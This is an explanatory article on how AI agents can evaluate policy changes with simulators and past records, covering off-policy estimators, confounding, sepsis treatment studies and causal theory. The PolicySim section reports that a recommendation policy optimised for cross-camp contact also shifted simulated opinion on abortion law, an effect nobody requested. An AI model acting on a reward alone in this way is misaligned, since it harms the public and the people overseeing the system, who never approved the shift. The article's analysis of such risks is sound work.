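# Can AI agents reliably test policy changes in simulation before acting for real?

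## What does it mean for an AI agent to test a policy change in simulation?

Testing a policy change in simulation means trying it in a computer model of a system, or simulator, before making it in the real system. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, whether a law, a company rule or the decision rule in software. The simulator returns outcomes for actions that nobody has taken in the real system. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) note in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that planners in transport, public health and economics have long relied on such models.

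AI agents can now do all of that work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt how they act. Many current agents run on a large language model (LLM), which lets them read documents, write code and operate other software. If such an agent has a simulator and the authority to change the real system, it can devise a change, test it thousands of times overnight and put it into effect in the morning.

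Most of the systems at issue, such as clinics, markets and social platforms, are sociotechnical, meaning their results depend on both technology and the people who respond to it. Those people may change their behaviour once the policy changes, and a useful simulator has to get that response roughly right.

### An invented group of clinics

Suppose a group of clinics offers 200 appointments a day and patients miss 20% of them, so an average of 40 slots go unused each day. Staff decide which patients to call beforehand, and they seldom overbook. An AI agent is now allowed to change both practices. *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes overbooking as scheduling more patients than there are slots, and double-booking as giving two patients the same appointment. The 20% is invented but ordinary. *Block Scheduling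 in Two-stage Outpatient Clinics* (2025) uses a 0.2 chance of absence for one group of patients and 0.3 for another, and books two extra patients for every ten in the first group.

If the agent arranges a call to every patient and the share who miss their appointments falls to 10%, 180 patients attend each day instead of 160. The difference of 20 patients is the treatment effect of the calls, which is the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patients on the same day, so one of them is always a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different action. A simulator is meant to supply that missing outcome, which is also why it is hard to check. Luo and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy testing fails here because nobody can observe the outcomes of actions that weren't taken.

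### From proposal to action

The agent starts by proposing a change. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), an LLM "planner" proposed seven-bracket income-tax schedules. It started from a flat tax or the US federal schedule and changed each rate by a limited amount at a time.

Next the agent runs the proposal in the simulation. The planner tested its tax schedules on 100 simulated workers, each an LLM prompted with an occupation and outlook drawn from census data, who chose how many hours to work. The run has to last long enough for the simulated people to adjust. The planner reached 62% of the best attainable welfare score when a simulated tax year had 8 steps and 90% when it had 128, although the runs with longer tax years also had more steps in total.

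The agent then compares the new policy with the present one. Because chance affects the simulated results, it has to run both policies many times, preferably with the same random draws for each. Karten and colleagues used simulated workers to compare their planner's tax schedules with the 2024 federal rates and with a standard formula from tax theory.

An agent comparing policies in simulation needs a definition of "better", which the simulator cannot provide. For example, a clinic schedule that shortens patients' waits may leave doctors idle or keep them late. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) examined whether LLM agents playing patients, physicians and operations staff could supply the weights for such trade-offs. When the agents chose between two ways of running an emergency department, their choices depended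 largely on which option was presented first. Accounting for differences in waiting time and opening hours, in addition to presentation order, improved predictions of their choices in only two of six combinations of model and role. Clinic managers would do better to set the weights themselves before the agent starts searching for a policy.

The agent then acts, with more or less freedom. *Digital Twin AI* (2026) describes systems at intermediate levels of autonomy that recommend actions and carry them out once approved, and fully autonomous systems that detect and correct deviations on their own. In *APEX* (2026), a model for agent-assisted production scheduling, a person must release an accepted plan before it is executed, and approval of the planning rules is separate from approval of any single plan. Similarly, in the clinics, a manager who approves Tuesday's appointment list has not approved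 the rule that will generate every later list.

### Why simulate at all

Yang, Li and Rodríguez (2026), in *Simulate, Reason, Decide*, give the usual reasons: real experiments can be "expensive, risky, or ethically infeasible".

Testing a policy change in simulation can be much faster than running a real trial. Suppose the agent wants to know whether a new wording for the reminder call cuts the share of missed appointments from 20% to 18%. A real trial that gives each wording to half the patients needs about 12,000 appointments for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 200 appointments a day, this takes 60 working days. Testing fifty wordings one after another would take about twelve years, while a simulator can test them all in an afternoon.

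Testing a badly worded reminder on real patients does little harm, but testing a poor overbooking rule on them leaves sick people sitting in a corridor. For social platforms, *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying only on A/B tests, in which a company gives some users the new version and others the old, because the company learns of damage after causing it, sometimes too late to reverse it. Simulation also lets people rehearse events that nobody can stage. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) let five university emergency planners rehearse evacuations of a ceremony with 12,278 simulated attendees, with most rounds taking about a second. The planners intervened, watched, questioned individual simulated people and branched off to try something else. One of them noticed that attendees with accessibility needs had to cross the whole stadium during a shooting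 to reach a ramp. The team had never raised this in its earlier exercises, and the discovery was useful whether or not the simulated crowd moved realistically, since anyone could check the ramp's position on a map.

### Three kinds of simulator

In a hand-built process model, a modeller writes down the rules by which the system moves from one state to the next. Researchers have often tested clinic booking rules this way with discrete-event simulation, where the model jumps from event to event: a patient arrives, a consultation ends, a doctor becomes free. Epidemic models belong to the same family. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, made an LLM agent the mayor of a simulated city of one million, where it set business restrictions every week. The transmission rate in their model is a product,

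β = β₀ · b · g · ε,

where β₀ is the baseline rate and ε is daily noise. The effect of restrictions is g = 1 − 0.8G, with G running from 0 (open) to 1 (closed), so that full closure cuts transmission by 80%. The factor b stands for the public's own caution. In one version of the city b is always 1. In the other b = 1/(1 + 0.0005C), where C is the recent daily count of reported cases, and 2,000 cases a day therefore halve transmission with no order from the mayor. Case numbers came out far lower in the second city under every variant of the agent. A modeller who omits that one line leaves much more for restrictions to achieve.

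Some simulators are learned from records. For the clinics, one would fit a statistical model or a neural network to past appointments (who missed one, at what hour, after what reminder) and use it to generate simulated days. Such models often form part of a digital twin, which *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as a virtual representation of a physical asset or process that uses data and simulators for prediction and control. In calibration, by contrast, the modeller writes the equations by hand and uses data only to set the numbers in them, as Yang and colleagues did with their epidemic models.

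The newest kind of simulation is a population of simulated people, in which language models are prompted or trained to answer or act as particular people would. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* that, until recently, modellers had to encode by hand how each agent decides, whom it talks to and what it remembers. An LLM produces all this from a written description. It can also react to things that no booking equation includes, such as the tone of a reminder message. But it may not react as patients would. Smith (2026) found in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups.

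Builders can combine different kinds of simulation. In *WhatIf*, a language model generates each attendee's destination and reason for going there, and a hand-built engine computes how the attendee moves through the crowd to reach it.

### PolicySim, a working example

*PolicySim* automates most of the loop. Huang and colleagues built a simulated social platform from a sample of 924 Twitter users interested in politics. An LLM agent represented each user, with a profile, a memory and actions such as posting, replying, liking and following. The researchers trained the agents' underlying model, a small one with three billion parameters, on what real users had written and done.

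The policy under test decides which posts reach which users, or how widely a user's posts spread. A contextual bandit proposes the policy. This algorithm chooses among options by their features, receives a reward for the ones it chose, and adjusts its later choices accordingly. In each round, the bandit picks pairs of users and posts, and the simulated users' reactions determine the reward. When the aim was contact between opposing camps, the reward increased with the distance between the two users' opinions and with the strength of the reaction, and decreased with the toxicity of the reply. One neural network predicts the reward of each pair, a second estimates how much too low that prediction may be, and the bandit ranks the pairs by the sum of the two outputs.

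In the simulator, the share of interactions that crossed opinion lines rose from 4% to 56%, and average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. In a second simulated experiment, where a fifth of the users began by posting a false claim, the misinformation ratio fell from 40% to 24%. Simpler bandit algorithms reduced it to 26% and 30%.

Huang and colleagues compared their simulated users with real ones. The agents matched the real user's recorded action 65.6% of the time, against 36.1% for random choice and 60.6% for the same language model without the extra training. The researchers also gave the agents news from 2022 about abortion law and reported that the agents' average opinion followed the expected course, but they did not compare it with an opinion poll. They also did not check the policies' simulated effects against real ones. No platform applied the winning rules, and the researchers did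 not try to reproduce the known result of any past policy change.

Under the rule that scored best on cross-camp contact, the average opinion on anti-abortion legislation also moved from 0.01 to 0.38, on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (for). Nobody had asked for this shift, and the reward did not include it. If the simulator was right, an agent that acted on the reward alone would have increased contact but also shifted public opinion considerably on a contested law.

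### Four claims of increasing strength

How good a simulator has to be depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Ye and colleagues grade the uses of simulated societies in three steps, from exploring ideas, through explaining why something happens, to evaluating interventions, and they ask for stricter checks at each. For an agent that is about to act, the last of these steps needs dividing further. A simulation may have to support any of four claims, from weakest to strongest:

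1. The change runs without breaking anything.
2. It helps rather than harms.
3. It beats the alternatives.
4. Its benefit and its worst case have a stated size.

The first claim is largely about whether the code and procedure are sound. *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (2026) shows how an agent can enforce this. LLM agents rewrite scheduling rules for a factory, and each candidate rule must complete a whole series of simulation runs. A rule that crashes can be repaired only a limited number of times before it is dropped. For the clinics, even a crude simulator would expose a booking rule that assigns patients to a closed site.

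The second claim concerns the sign of the treatment effect, and to support it the simulator must capture some of the causes at work. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that a simulation that merely looks believable is acceptable for brainstorming and prototyping, but that useful counterfactuals require plausible mechanisms. The claim also depends on which outcomes someone chose to measure, as the unrequested opinion shift in *PolicySim* illustrates.

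To support the third claim, a simulator must rank the candidate policies, including the present one, in the right order. It can do this even if it gets the size of every effect wrong. For example, a simulator that doubles the effect of each policy still ranks them correctly. Policies with similar effects are harder to rank. Yang and colleagues had LLM agents rank six to nine candidate policies in each of several simulated settings. With one of the language models they used, 82% of their system's top three choices for COVID-19 were in the preferred set, which came from another, more elaborate simulator. Rival methods scored 63% to 71%. For measles, their system scored 61% and one rival scored 72%. The scores therefore measure agreement with that simulator, and the real ranking of the policies remains unknown.

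An agent needs the fourth claim when it must stay within a budget or a safety limit. Suppose the clinics' agent calls every patient and also books 220 people for the 200 slots. If 10% stay away, 198 attend on average, which is 38 more than before and just within capacity. Even if patients miss appointments independently of one another, more than 200 will arrive on about three days in ten. But absences may not be independent, because a storm can keep many patients at home on one day and nearly all 220 may come on a mild day. The average can then stay at 198 while the worst days become much more crowded. A simulator that treats absences as independent will miss this, even if it correctly predicts that the policy helps and that it beats every other candidate.

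## What can past records alone say about an untried policy?

An agent can learn something from the clinics' records of past appointments before anyone builds a simulator. Some patients received a reminder call and some did not. If the agent wants to call everyone, the attendance of those who received a call is evidence about how that policy would do. This is called off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how a new policy would do from records made under another policy. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) divides the standard methods into those that reweight the records, those that predict outcomes with a fitted model, and those that do both.

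### Reweighting the records

Suppose the records cover 10,000 patients with one appointment each, and a computer picked 20% of them at random for a call. Of the 2,000 patients it picked, 84% attended, compared with 79% of the other 8,000.

Importance weighting counts a record more heavily if the new policy is likelier than the old one to take the action in that record. The estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ).

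V̂ is the estimated value of the new policy, n is the number of records, and Σᵢ sums over those records. For patient i, xᵢ is what the clinic knew beforehand, aᵢ is the action (call or no call), and rᵢ is the outcome (1 if the patient attended, 0 if not). The new policy takes action a for a patient described by x with probability π(a | x), and the old policy took it with probability μ(a | x). The ratio wᵢ is the record's weight.

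The new policy calls every patient, whereas the old one called each patient with probability 0.2. Each patient who received a call therefore has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, and everyone else has a weight of 0. Of the 2,000 patients called, 1,680 (84%) attended, so the estimated attendance rate under the new policy is 5 × 1,680 / 10,000 = 84%. At 200 appointments a day, that means 168 patients would attend instead of the present 160. The standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 2,000), or about 0.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 82.4% to 85.6%.

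The standard error is this small only because the computer called exactly 2,000 patients. If it had tossed a weighted coin for each patient, the standard error would have been 1.9 points. It might have called 2,100 patients, for example, and the formula would have returned 88% just because more people than expected had a weight of 5. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n brings the estimate back to 84% and the standard error back to 0.8 points. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) found that this weighted version is usually more accurate, although it is biased.

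### Predicting outcomes with a model

The direct method fits a model to the records and uses it to predict each patient's outcome under the new policy:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q(xᵢ, a).

Here q(x, a) is the predicted outcome of action a for a patient with characteristics x, and Σₐ sums over the possible actions. For a policy of calling everyone, the formula gives the average predicted attendance after a call. A model that used only whether the patient received a call would give 84% again. A better model would also use age, distance from the clinic and past absences.

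The problem is that q returns a number for any action, even one that hardly appears in the records. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, which used an algorithm to search for better herbal prescriptions, acknowledges that its figures for rarely or never used treatments come from prediction, not clinical evidence. To reduce the risk, the researchers let the algorithm recommend only treatment intensities that already appeared in the records.

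A simulator learned from records is an elaborate form of the direct method, so the weaknesses of the records carry over to it, even if its simulated days look realistic.

### When staff choose whom to call

Clinics rarely choose at random which patients to call. Suppose instead the staff choose, and half the 10,000 patients are at high risk of missing their appointment. Staff call 80% of the high-risk patients and 10% of the others.

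| Patients | Received a call | Of whom attended | No call | Of whom attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 4,000 | 2,800 (70%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |
| Low-risk | 500 | 460 (92%) | 4,500 | 4,050 (90%) |
| All | 4,500 | 3,260 (72.4%) | 5,500 | 4,650 (84.5%) |

Calls now appear to lower attendance by about 12 points, although they raise it by 10 points in the high-risk group and 2 points in the low-risk group. This is because staff mostly called people who were likely to stay away anyway.

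If the records include each patient's risk group, the error is easy to correct. Each high-risk patient who received a call is given a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each low-risk one a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The estimated attendance if everyone is called is then (1.25 × 2,800 + 10 × 460) / 10,000 = 81%. A direct method that makes a separate prediction for each group averages 70% and 92%, which also gives 81%. But if the records omit risk, both methods give 72.4%, and the agent would conclude that calling everyone lowers attendance from its present 79.1%. This distortion, called confounding, arises when something unrecorded influenced both the action and the outcome. More records would not help, because they would only bring the estimate closer to the same wrong number.

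Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, give three assumptions under which past records determine a policy's value. The first is that no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. The second, overlap, is that every action had some chance of occurring in every situation. The third, consistency, is that the recorded outcome is the one the same action would produce under the new policy. An AI agent can easily break consistency. For example, if a receptionist who knew the patients made the old calls, records of those calls are poor evidence about how calls in a synthetic voice would go.

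### Why the doubly robust estimator survives one mistake

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method's prediction and corrects it with the reweighted errors that the model made on real records:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

Suppose the records include risk, but a modeller ignores it and predicts that 80% of patients would attend if everybody were called. Among the high-risk patients who received a call, 2,800 attended where the model predicted 3,200, an error of −400. Among the low-risk patients who received a call, 460 attended where it predicted 400, an error of +60. With the correct weights, the correction is (1.25 × −400 + 10 × 60) / 10,000, or one percentage point, which raises the estimate to the correct 81%.

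Now suppose the model correctly predicts 70% and 92%, but the analyst wrongly assumes that every patient had a 45% chance of getting a call from staff. This makes the weights wrong, but the model's errors add up to zero within each group, so the correction is zero and the estimate is again 81%.

The same reasoning holds in general. When the weights are right, the reweighted errors equal, on average, the model's error about the new policy, so adding them cancels it. The weights hardly matter when the model is right, because there is no error to cancel.

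If both the model and the weights are wrong, the protection is gone. Combining the 80% model with the 45% weights gives 72.4%, the same answer as ignoring risk. An unrecorded confounder makes both wrong, since neither can be adjusted for information that nobody wrote down.

### Overlap and long sequences

The clinics' staff seldom overbook, and if they have never booked more than 205 patients for 200 slots, their records contain no example of booking 220. An importance weight would then require dividing by zero, and a direct method would have to extrapolate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys the theory of learning from fixed records, in which a coverage coefficient measures how poorly the records cover the situations the new policy leads to. The number of records required grows with this coefficient. If it is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the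 old policy without further assumptions.

Overlap can also be present but thin. Analysts often measure this with the effective sample size, (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ², which is the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. In the example where staff chose whom to call, the 4,500 patients who received a call are only as informative as about 1,800 equally weighted records, because 500 low-risk patients carry half the total weight.

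Medical examples are more extreme. *Smart Imitator* compared treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The effective sample size was 37,915 for the doctors' policy and between 80 and 1,266 for the policies that algorithms had learned. The learned policy with the best estimate had an estimated mortality of 11.87%, against 21.36% for the doctors, but its effective sample size was only 860, about 2% of the doctors'. The paper gives the 11.87% a margin of ±0.01, but even 860 independent patients would give a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

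Sequences of decisions make overlap much worse. The weight of a whole sequence is the product of the weights at each step, so it is zero if the sequence includes any action the new policy would never have taken. Suppose patients have ten appointments each, and the old and new policies agree half the time on whether to call. The chance that a patient's whole record matches the new policy is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. Of 10,000 patients, about ten remain, and an attendance rate estimated from ten people has a standard error of around 12 percentage points. If the policies agreed nine times in ten, about 35% of the records would match.

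Many direct methods avoid this by joining pieces of different patients' histories, which is valid if the recorded state at each moment contains everything relevant to what happens next (the Markov assumption). Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, checked this assumption on hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. Two statistical tests rejected it when the state covered only the latest one, two or three hours, but not when it covered four. An insulin policy learned from one-hour states had an estimated score of −90.8, compared with −52.6 for one learned from four-hour states. A score of 0 would mean that blood glucose never left the normal range. For the clinics, a state that recorded only today's appointment might leave out the two the patient missed last month.

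### The 2021 benchmark

The benchmark by Voloshin and colleagues is several years old but still a useful guide to what makes these estimators fail. The researchers tested 33 methods in eight simulated environments, from small graphs to a racing video game. They could run each new policy 10,000 times because the environments were simulated, which gave them its true value to compare with the estimates.

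No method was consistently best. The most successful one, a hybrid similar to the doubly robust estimator, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of the test conditions. A direct method called fitted Q evaluation, which learns the expected total of future rewards after each action, did so in 24%. Hybrids often did worse than simple direct methods when the environment was random or when the researchers had to estimate the old policy's probabilities from data.

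When the sequence was short and the two policies were similar, increasing the difference between the policies made the estimates about a hundred times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the sequence's length made them about ten times less accurate. Many researchers had thought length was the main danger. The result suggests that an agent can estimate small departures from current practice much better than radical ones.

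Learning a model of the environment and running the new policy in that simulation was often one of the worst direct methods, except in small environments with plenty of data. Small errors in predicting the next state accumulated over long sequences. In the racing game, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, no direct method convincingly beat averaging the old policy's results.

Voloshin and colleagues also note that in practice nobody can tune an off-policy estimator in the usual way, because there is no known answer to tune it against. They considered only settings with full overlap and left confounding by human decision-makers for later work, so real records are likely to be harder to work with.

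### Confidence intervals

More recent work focuses on how uncertain an estimate is. Shi reviews confidence intervals based on probability inequalities, normal approximations, resampling of the records and other techniques. For the doubly robust estimator, a standard interval is valid in large samples if the errors in the weights and in the outcome model both shrink faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the number of observations. This is a mild requirement, since at exactly that rate, halving an error takes sixteen times as much data. But nearly all the intervals assume that the policy was fixed in advance. An agent that has searched the same records for the best policy violates this assumption, and Shi describes the problem as particularly hard when several policies tie for best.

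*PERRY* offers a way to use a simulator and real records together. It builds on prediction-powered inference, which corrects a large number of model predictions with a small number of real outcomes:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)).

The estimate θ̂ is the average prediction f(Xⱼ) over N cases with unknown outcomes, plus the average error (outcome minus prediction) on n cases with known outcomes Yᵢ. Suppose a simulator predicts that 90% of patients attend after a call. The simulator also predicts 90% for the 2,000 patients whom the computer picked at random, but 84% of them attended. The correction of −6 points brings the estimate to 84%, which the clinics could have calculated from those 2,000 outcomes alone. The simulator helps only if its predictions distinguish patients who will attend from those who won't, because the errors then vary less than the outcomes and the interval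 narrows. The gain may be small. With random calls and the two risk groups above, a simulator that based its predictions only on each patient's group would narrow the interval by about 4%.

Mandyam and colleagues extend this idea to sequences of decisions with two methods. DR-PPI estimates a policy's average value over everyone by generating synthetic histories under the new policy and correcting their bias with reweighted real ones. CP-Gen gives an interval for people who start in a particular state, such as one stage of a disease. It pairs each real history with synthetic ones that begin in the same state, takes the differences in outcome, and reweights them to account for the change of policy. The range that contains, say, 95% of the reweighted differences sets the interval around the simulator's estimate.

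The researchers tested both on inventory management, robot control, a sepsis simulator and real hospital records. The intervals included the true values at the intended rate and were at least as narrow as the valid intervals from real records alone. These results are encouraging for correcting a simulator instead of just trusting it. But the weights depend on what the records contain, so the intervals don't account for unrecorded reasons behind a doctor's decision.

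### How much could unrecorded confounding change the answer?

Hess and colleagues drop the assumption of no unrecorded confounding and replace it with a limit on how strong such confounding can be. Let e(a, x) be the probability of action a given the recorded information x, and let e(a, x, u) be the probability given an unrecorded factor u as well. The limit is a number Γ, at least 1, such that

1/Γ ≤ [e(a, x) / (1 − e(a, x))] · [(1 − e(a, x, u)) / e(a, x, u)] ≤ Γ.

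Γ is an upper bound on the factor by which knowing u can change the odds of the action. If Γ is 1, there is no unrecorded confounding. If Γ is larger, the records support a range of policy values rather than a single value. Hess and colleagues derive the narrowest valid range and an efficient way to estimate it, then choose the policy with the best worst-case value.

For the clinics with risk missing from the records, Γ = 2 gives a range of 57% to 80% for attendance if staff called everyone. The true figure, 81%, is just outside this range because risk changed the staff's odds of calling by much more than a factor of two. Their odds of calling a low-risk patient were 1 to 9, against 9 to 11 for patients in general, a factor of about 7.4. Setting Γ to 7.4 widens the range to between 38% and 86%. Present attendance is 79.1%, so the agent could not tell whether calling everyone would help or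 harm. That is frustrating, but better than the confident wrong answer. The agent cannot get the right value of Γ from the records either, so someone who knows how the staff made their decisions has to judge it.

*EHR-MPC* (2026), which builds digital twins of sepsis patients, points out that importance weighting becomes unstable when a policy departs from what doctors do, while simulation depends on the accuracy of the model. It regards agreement between the two as stronger evidence than either alone. This is reasonable for errors that affect only one method, but if both estimates come from the same confounded records, they can agree on the wrong answer, as the two methods did at 72.4%.

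### A test against 663 advertising experiments

Advertising offers an unusually large test of whether confounding matters this much in practice. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 randomised experiments in which Facebook withheld an advertisement from a control group. The median experiment covered about 7.3 million users. The researchers then set the control groups aside and tried to recover the results by comparing users who saw the advertisement with users in the same test group who did not.

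They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how likely the user was to respond. The better of their two methods, double machine learning, predicts both who sees the advertisement and what users do, then combines the predictions in a way that limits the effect of errors in either. The other method, matching, compares users with similar predicted chances of seeing the advertisement. The table shows the median lift, the relative increase in each outcome due to the advertisement.

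| Outcome | Randomised experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method overstated the median lift roughly threefold for the first two kinds of outcome and almost fivefold for the last. An advertiser who needed a 10% increase in purchases to cover the cost would have bought a campaign that produced 5%. The medians had the right sign, so records of this quality may support the claim that a campaign helps but be useless for estimating how much.

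Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook runs an auction, within moments, to decide which advertisement a user sees, and it usually keeps no full record of the auction's inputs. Even thousands of facts about the user can't make up for missing the few that determined the choice. The researchers describe one earlier study that did recover an experimental result. Its author had built a separate bidding platform and kept the details of every bid.

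An AI agent that decides whom to call can log the information it used and the probability of each action it chose. If it also randomizes some of its choices, later evaluations will have overlap and no unrecorded reasons for the choices to account for. Records of human decisions seldom have either advantage.

### Sepsis treatment, from records to a trial

Researchers have applied these methods to sepsis for years. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced a system called the AI Clinician, which had learned from the records of 96,000 US patients. According to the announcement, its decisions matched or improved on the doctors' 98% of the time, a figure that came from records. The registry entry for a later bedside study, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists 64 planned participants, an observational design and an unknown status, with no update since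 February 2023. A study of that size and design could not have shown whether the system saves lives.

Estimates from past records also depend heavily on how researchers set up the problem. *Position* (2024), a position paper on learned treatment policies, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The algorithms' performance varied significantly with the evaluation measure and with how the researchers defined states and rewards, and random policies sometimes outperformed the learned ones. Researchers also commonly sort hospital records into regular blocks of several hours, although doctors act at irregular moments. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that policies trained on such blocks can adapt badly to irregular timing, and that the usual evaluation cannot detect this if it uses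 the same blocks.

Newer kinds of AI still depend on these methods. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) had language models propose treatment and estimated the results with fitted Q evaluation on 500 held-out patients. It used 4-hour blocks, but ensured that each recorded state came before the treatment.

The closest thing to a real test of such an estimate concerns vasopressin. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously, and doctors first give norepinephrine to raise it. If that is not enough, they may add vasopressin, but the best time to start it is unclear. The Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock (OVISS) study looked for that time in past records using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a rule that maximises a reward. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and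 Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the resulting rule started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the algorithm learned from more than 3,500 patients. Among nearly 11,000 others, those whose care had matched its advice were less likely to die in hospital.

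*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for doctors on reading AI studies, called the apparent benefit larger than expected and advised caution. Pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs had found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, so any benefit was small or absent. Patients whose care matches a good rule may also have had better care in general. Other records pointed the opposite way. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) studied 155 patients at one hospital, 57 of whom had received care that departed from its protocol. Among those 57, adverse events occurred in 47% of patients who got vasopressin early and in 18% of those who were not given it despite high norepinephrine doses. Doctors may have started it early in the patients who worried them most, and de Nadal warns against reading the difference as cause and effect.

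A randomised trial could separate these explanations. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a design in which whole hospitals follow one of two strategies and later switch. Doctors start vasopressin when the dose of other drugs reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute under one strategy, and 0.4 under the other. The results appeared in October 2026, and Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reports that among 3,959 patients in 13 US hospitals, starting earlier brought no benefit.

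The trial compared two fixed thresholds rather than the OVISS rule, which adapts to each patient, and the lower threshold was below the rule's typical starting dose. Doctors could also depart from their hospital's strategy when they judged it necessary, which would tend to shrink any difference. Earlier vasopressin may still help some patients, and the algorithm may be able to identify them. But much of the difference between the rule and ordinary practice was earlier treatment, and the trial found no sign that this helped its nearly 4,000 patients. That makes confounding a more plausible explanation for at least some of the lives the rule appeared to save.

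## Why can a simulator that reproduces the past be wrong about a change?

Suppose two teams each build a simulator for the clinics, using records from days when staff booked 200 patients for the 200 slots. In the fixed-absence simulator, 20% of patients miss their appointments whatever the clinics do. In the crowding simulator, overbooking lengthens the waits and some patients stop coming, so the missed share rises by 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of overbooking. Both simulators give 20% without overbooking, so they reproduce the past equally well.

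The agent now proposes to overbook by 25%.

| | Fixed-absence simulator | Crowding simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Patients booked | 250 | 250 |
| Share who miss their appointment | 20% | 20% + 0.4 × 25 = 30% |
| Patients who attend | 200 | 175 |
| Patients who miss care | 50 | 75 |

Now, 160 patients attend and 40 do not. If the fixed-absence simulator is right, the change fills every slot on an average day. If the crowding simulator is right, the 50 extra bookings bring in only 15 more patients, and the number who go without care nearly doubles. Booking even more people would not fill the slots, because attendance in the crowding simulator peaks at 180, when 300 are booked and 40% of them are absent.

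The two simulators are observationally equivalent, meaning they generate the same records but predict different results from an intervention. Ten more years of records under the same booking rule would not help to choose between them. Records of slight overbooking would help a little. With 205 patients booked, the crowding simulator predicts 21% absence instead of 20%. The clinics would need about 125 such days, and as many ordinary ones, for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Even then, staff may have overbooked on days when they expected more absences, which would look like an effect of crowding.

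### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes seeing from doing. Seeing means learning from records how often an outcome y accompanies an action x, written P(y | x). Doing means finding out how often y would occur if someone imposed x, written P(y | do(x)). Pearl adds a third category, imagining, which covers questions such as whether a patient who died would have lived under another treatment.

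*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) expresses all three with a structural causal model. The model has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable's value from other variables and unrecorded background factors. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the rest unchanged.

In one invented example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves all of these patients, but everyone else who takes it dies. Doctors prescribe it mostly to people with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't, for an overall survival rate of 44%. If a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. A simulator that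 treated the difference in the records as the drug's effect would match those records but recommend giving the drug to everyone, which would cut survival from 44% to 25%.

The causal hierarchy theorem generalises this. For almost any system, knowing everything one would observe leaves some questions about the effects of actions unanswered, and knowing all those effects leaves some questions about what would have happened otherwise unanswered. "Almost any" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The gap between observations and the effects of actions has no exceptions, because for every system there is another that produces identical records but in which actions have different effects.

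In one pair of systems in the paper, half the patients receive a treatment, and half of both the treated and untreated patients recover. In the first system, the treatment has no effect. In the second, it would cure a quarter of all patients, but those patients never receive it. Both systems produce the same records, yet treating everyone would leave recovery at 50% in the first and raise it to 75% in the second. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies the same problem for individual histories and quantifies how far one must depart from what was observed to resolve it.

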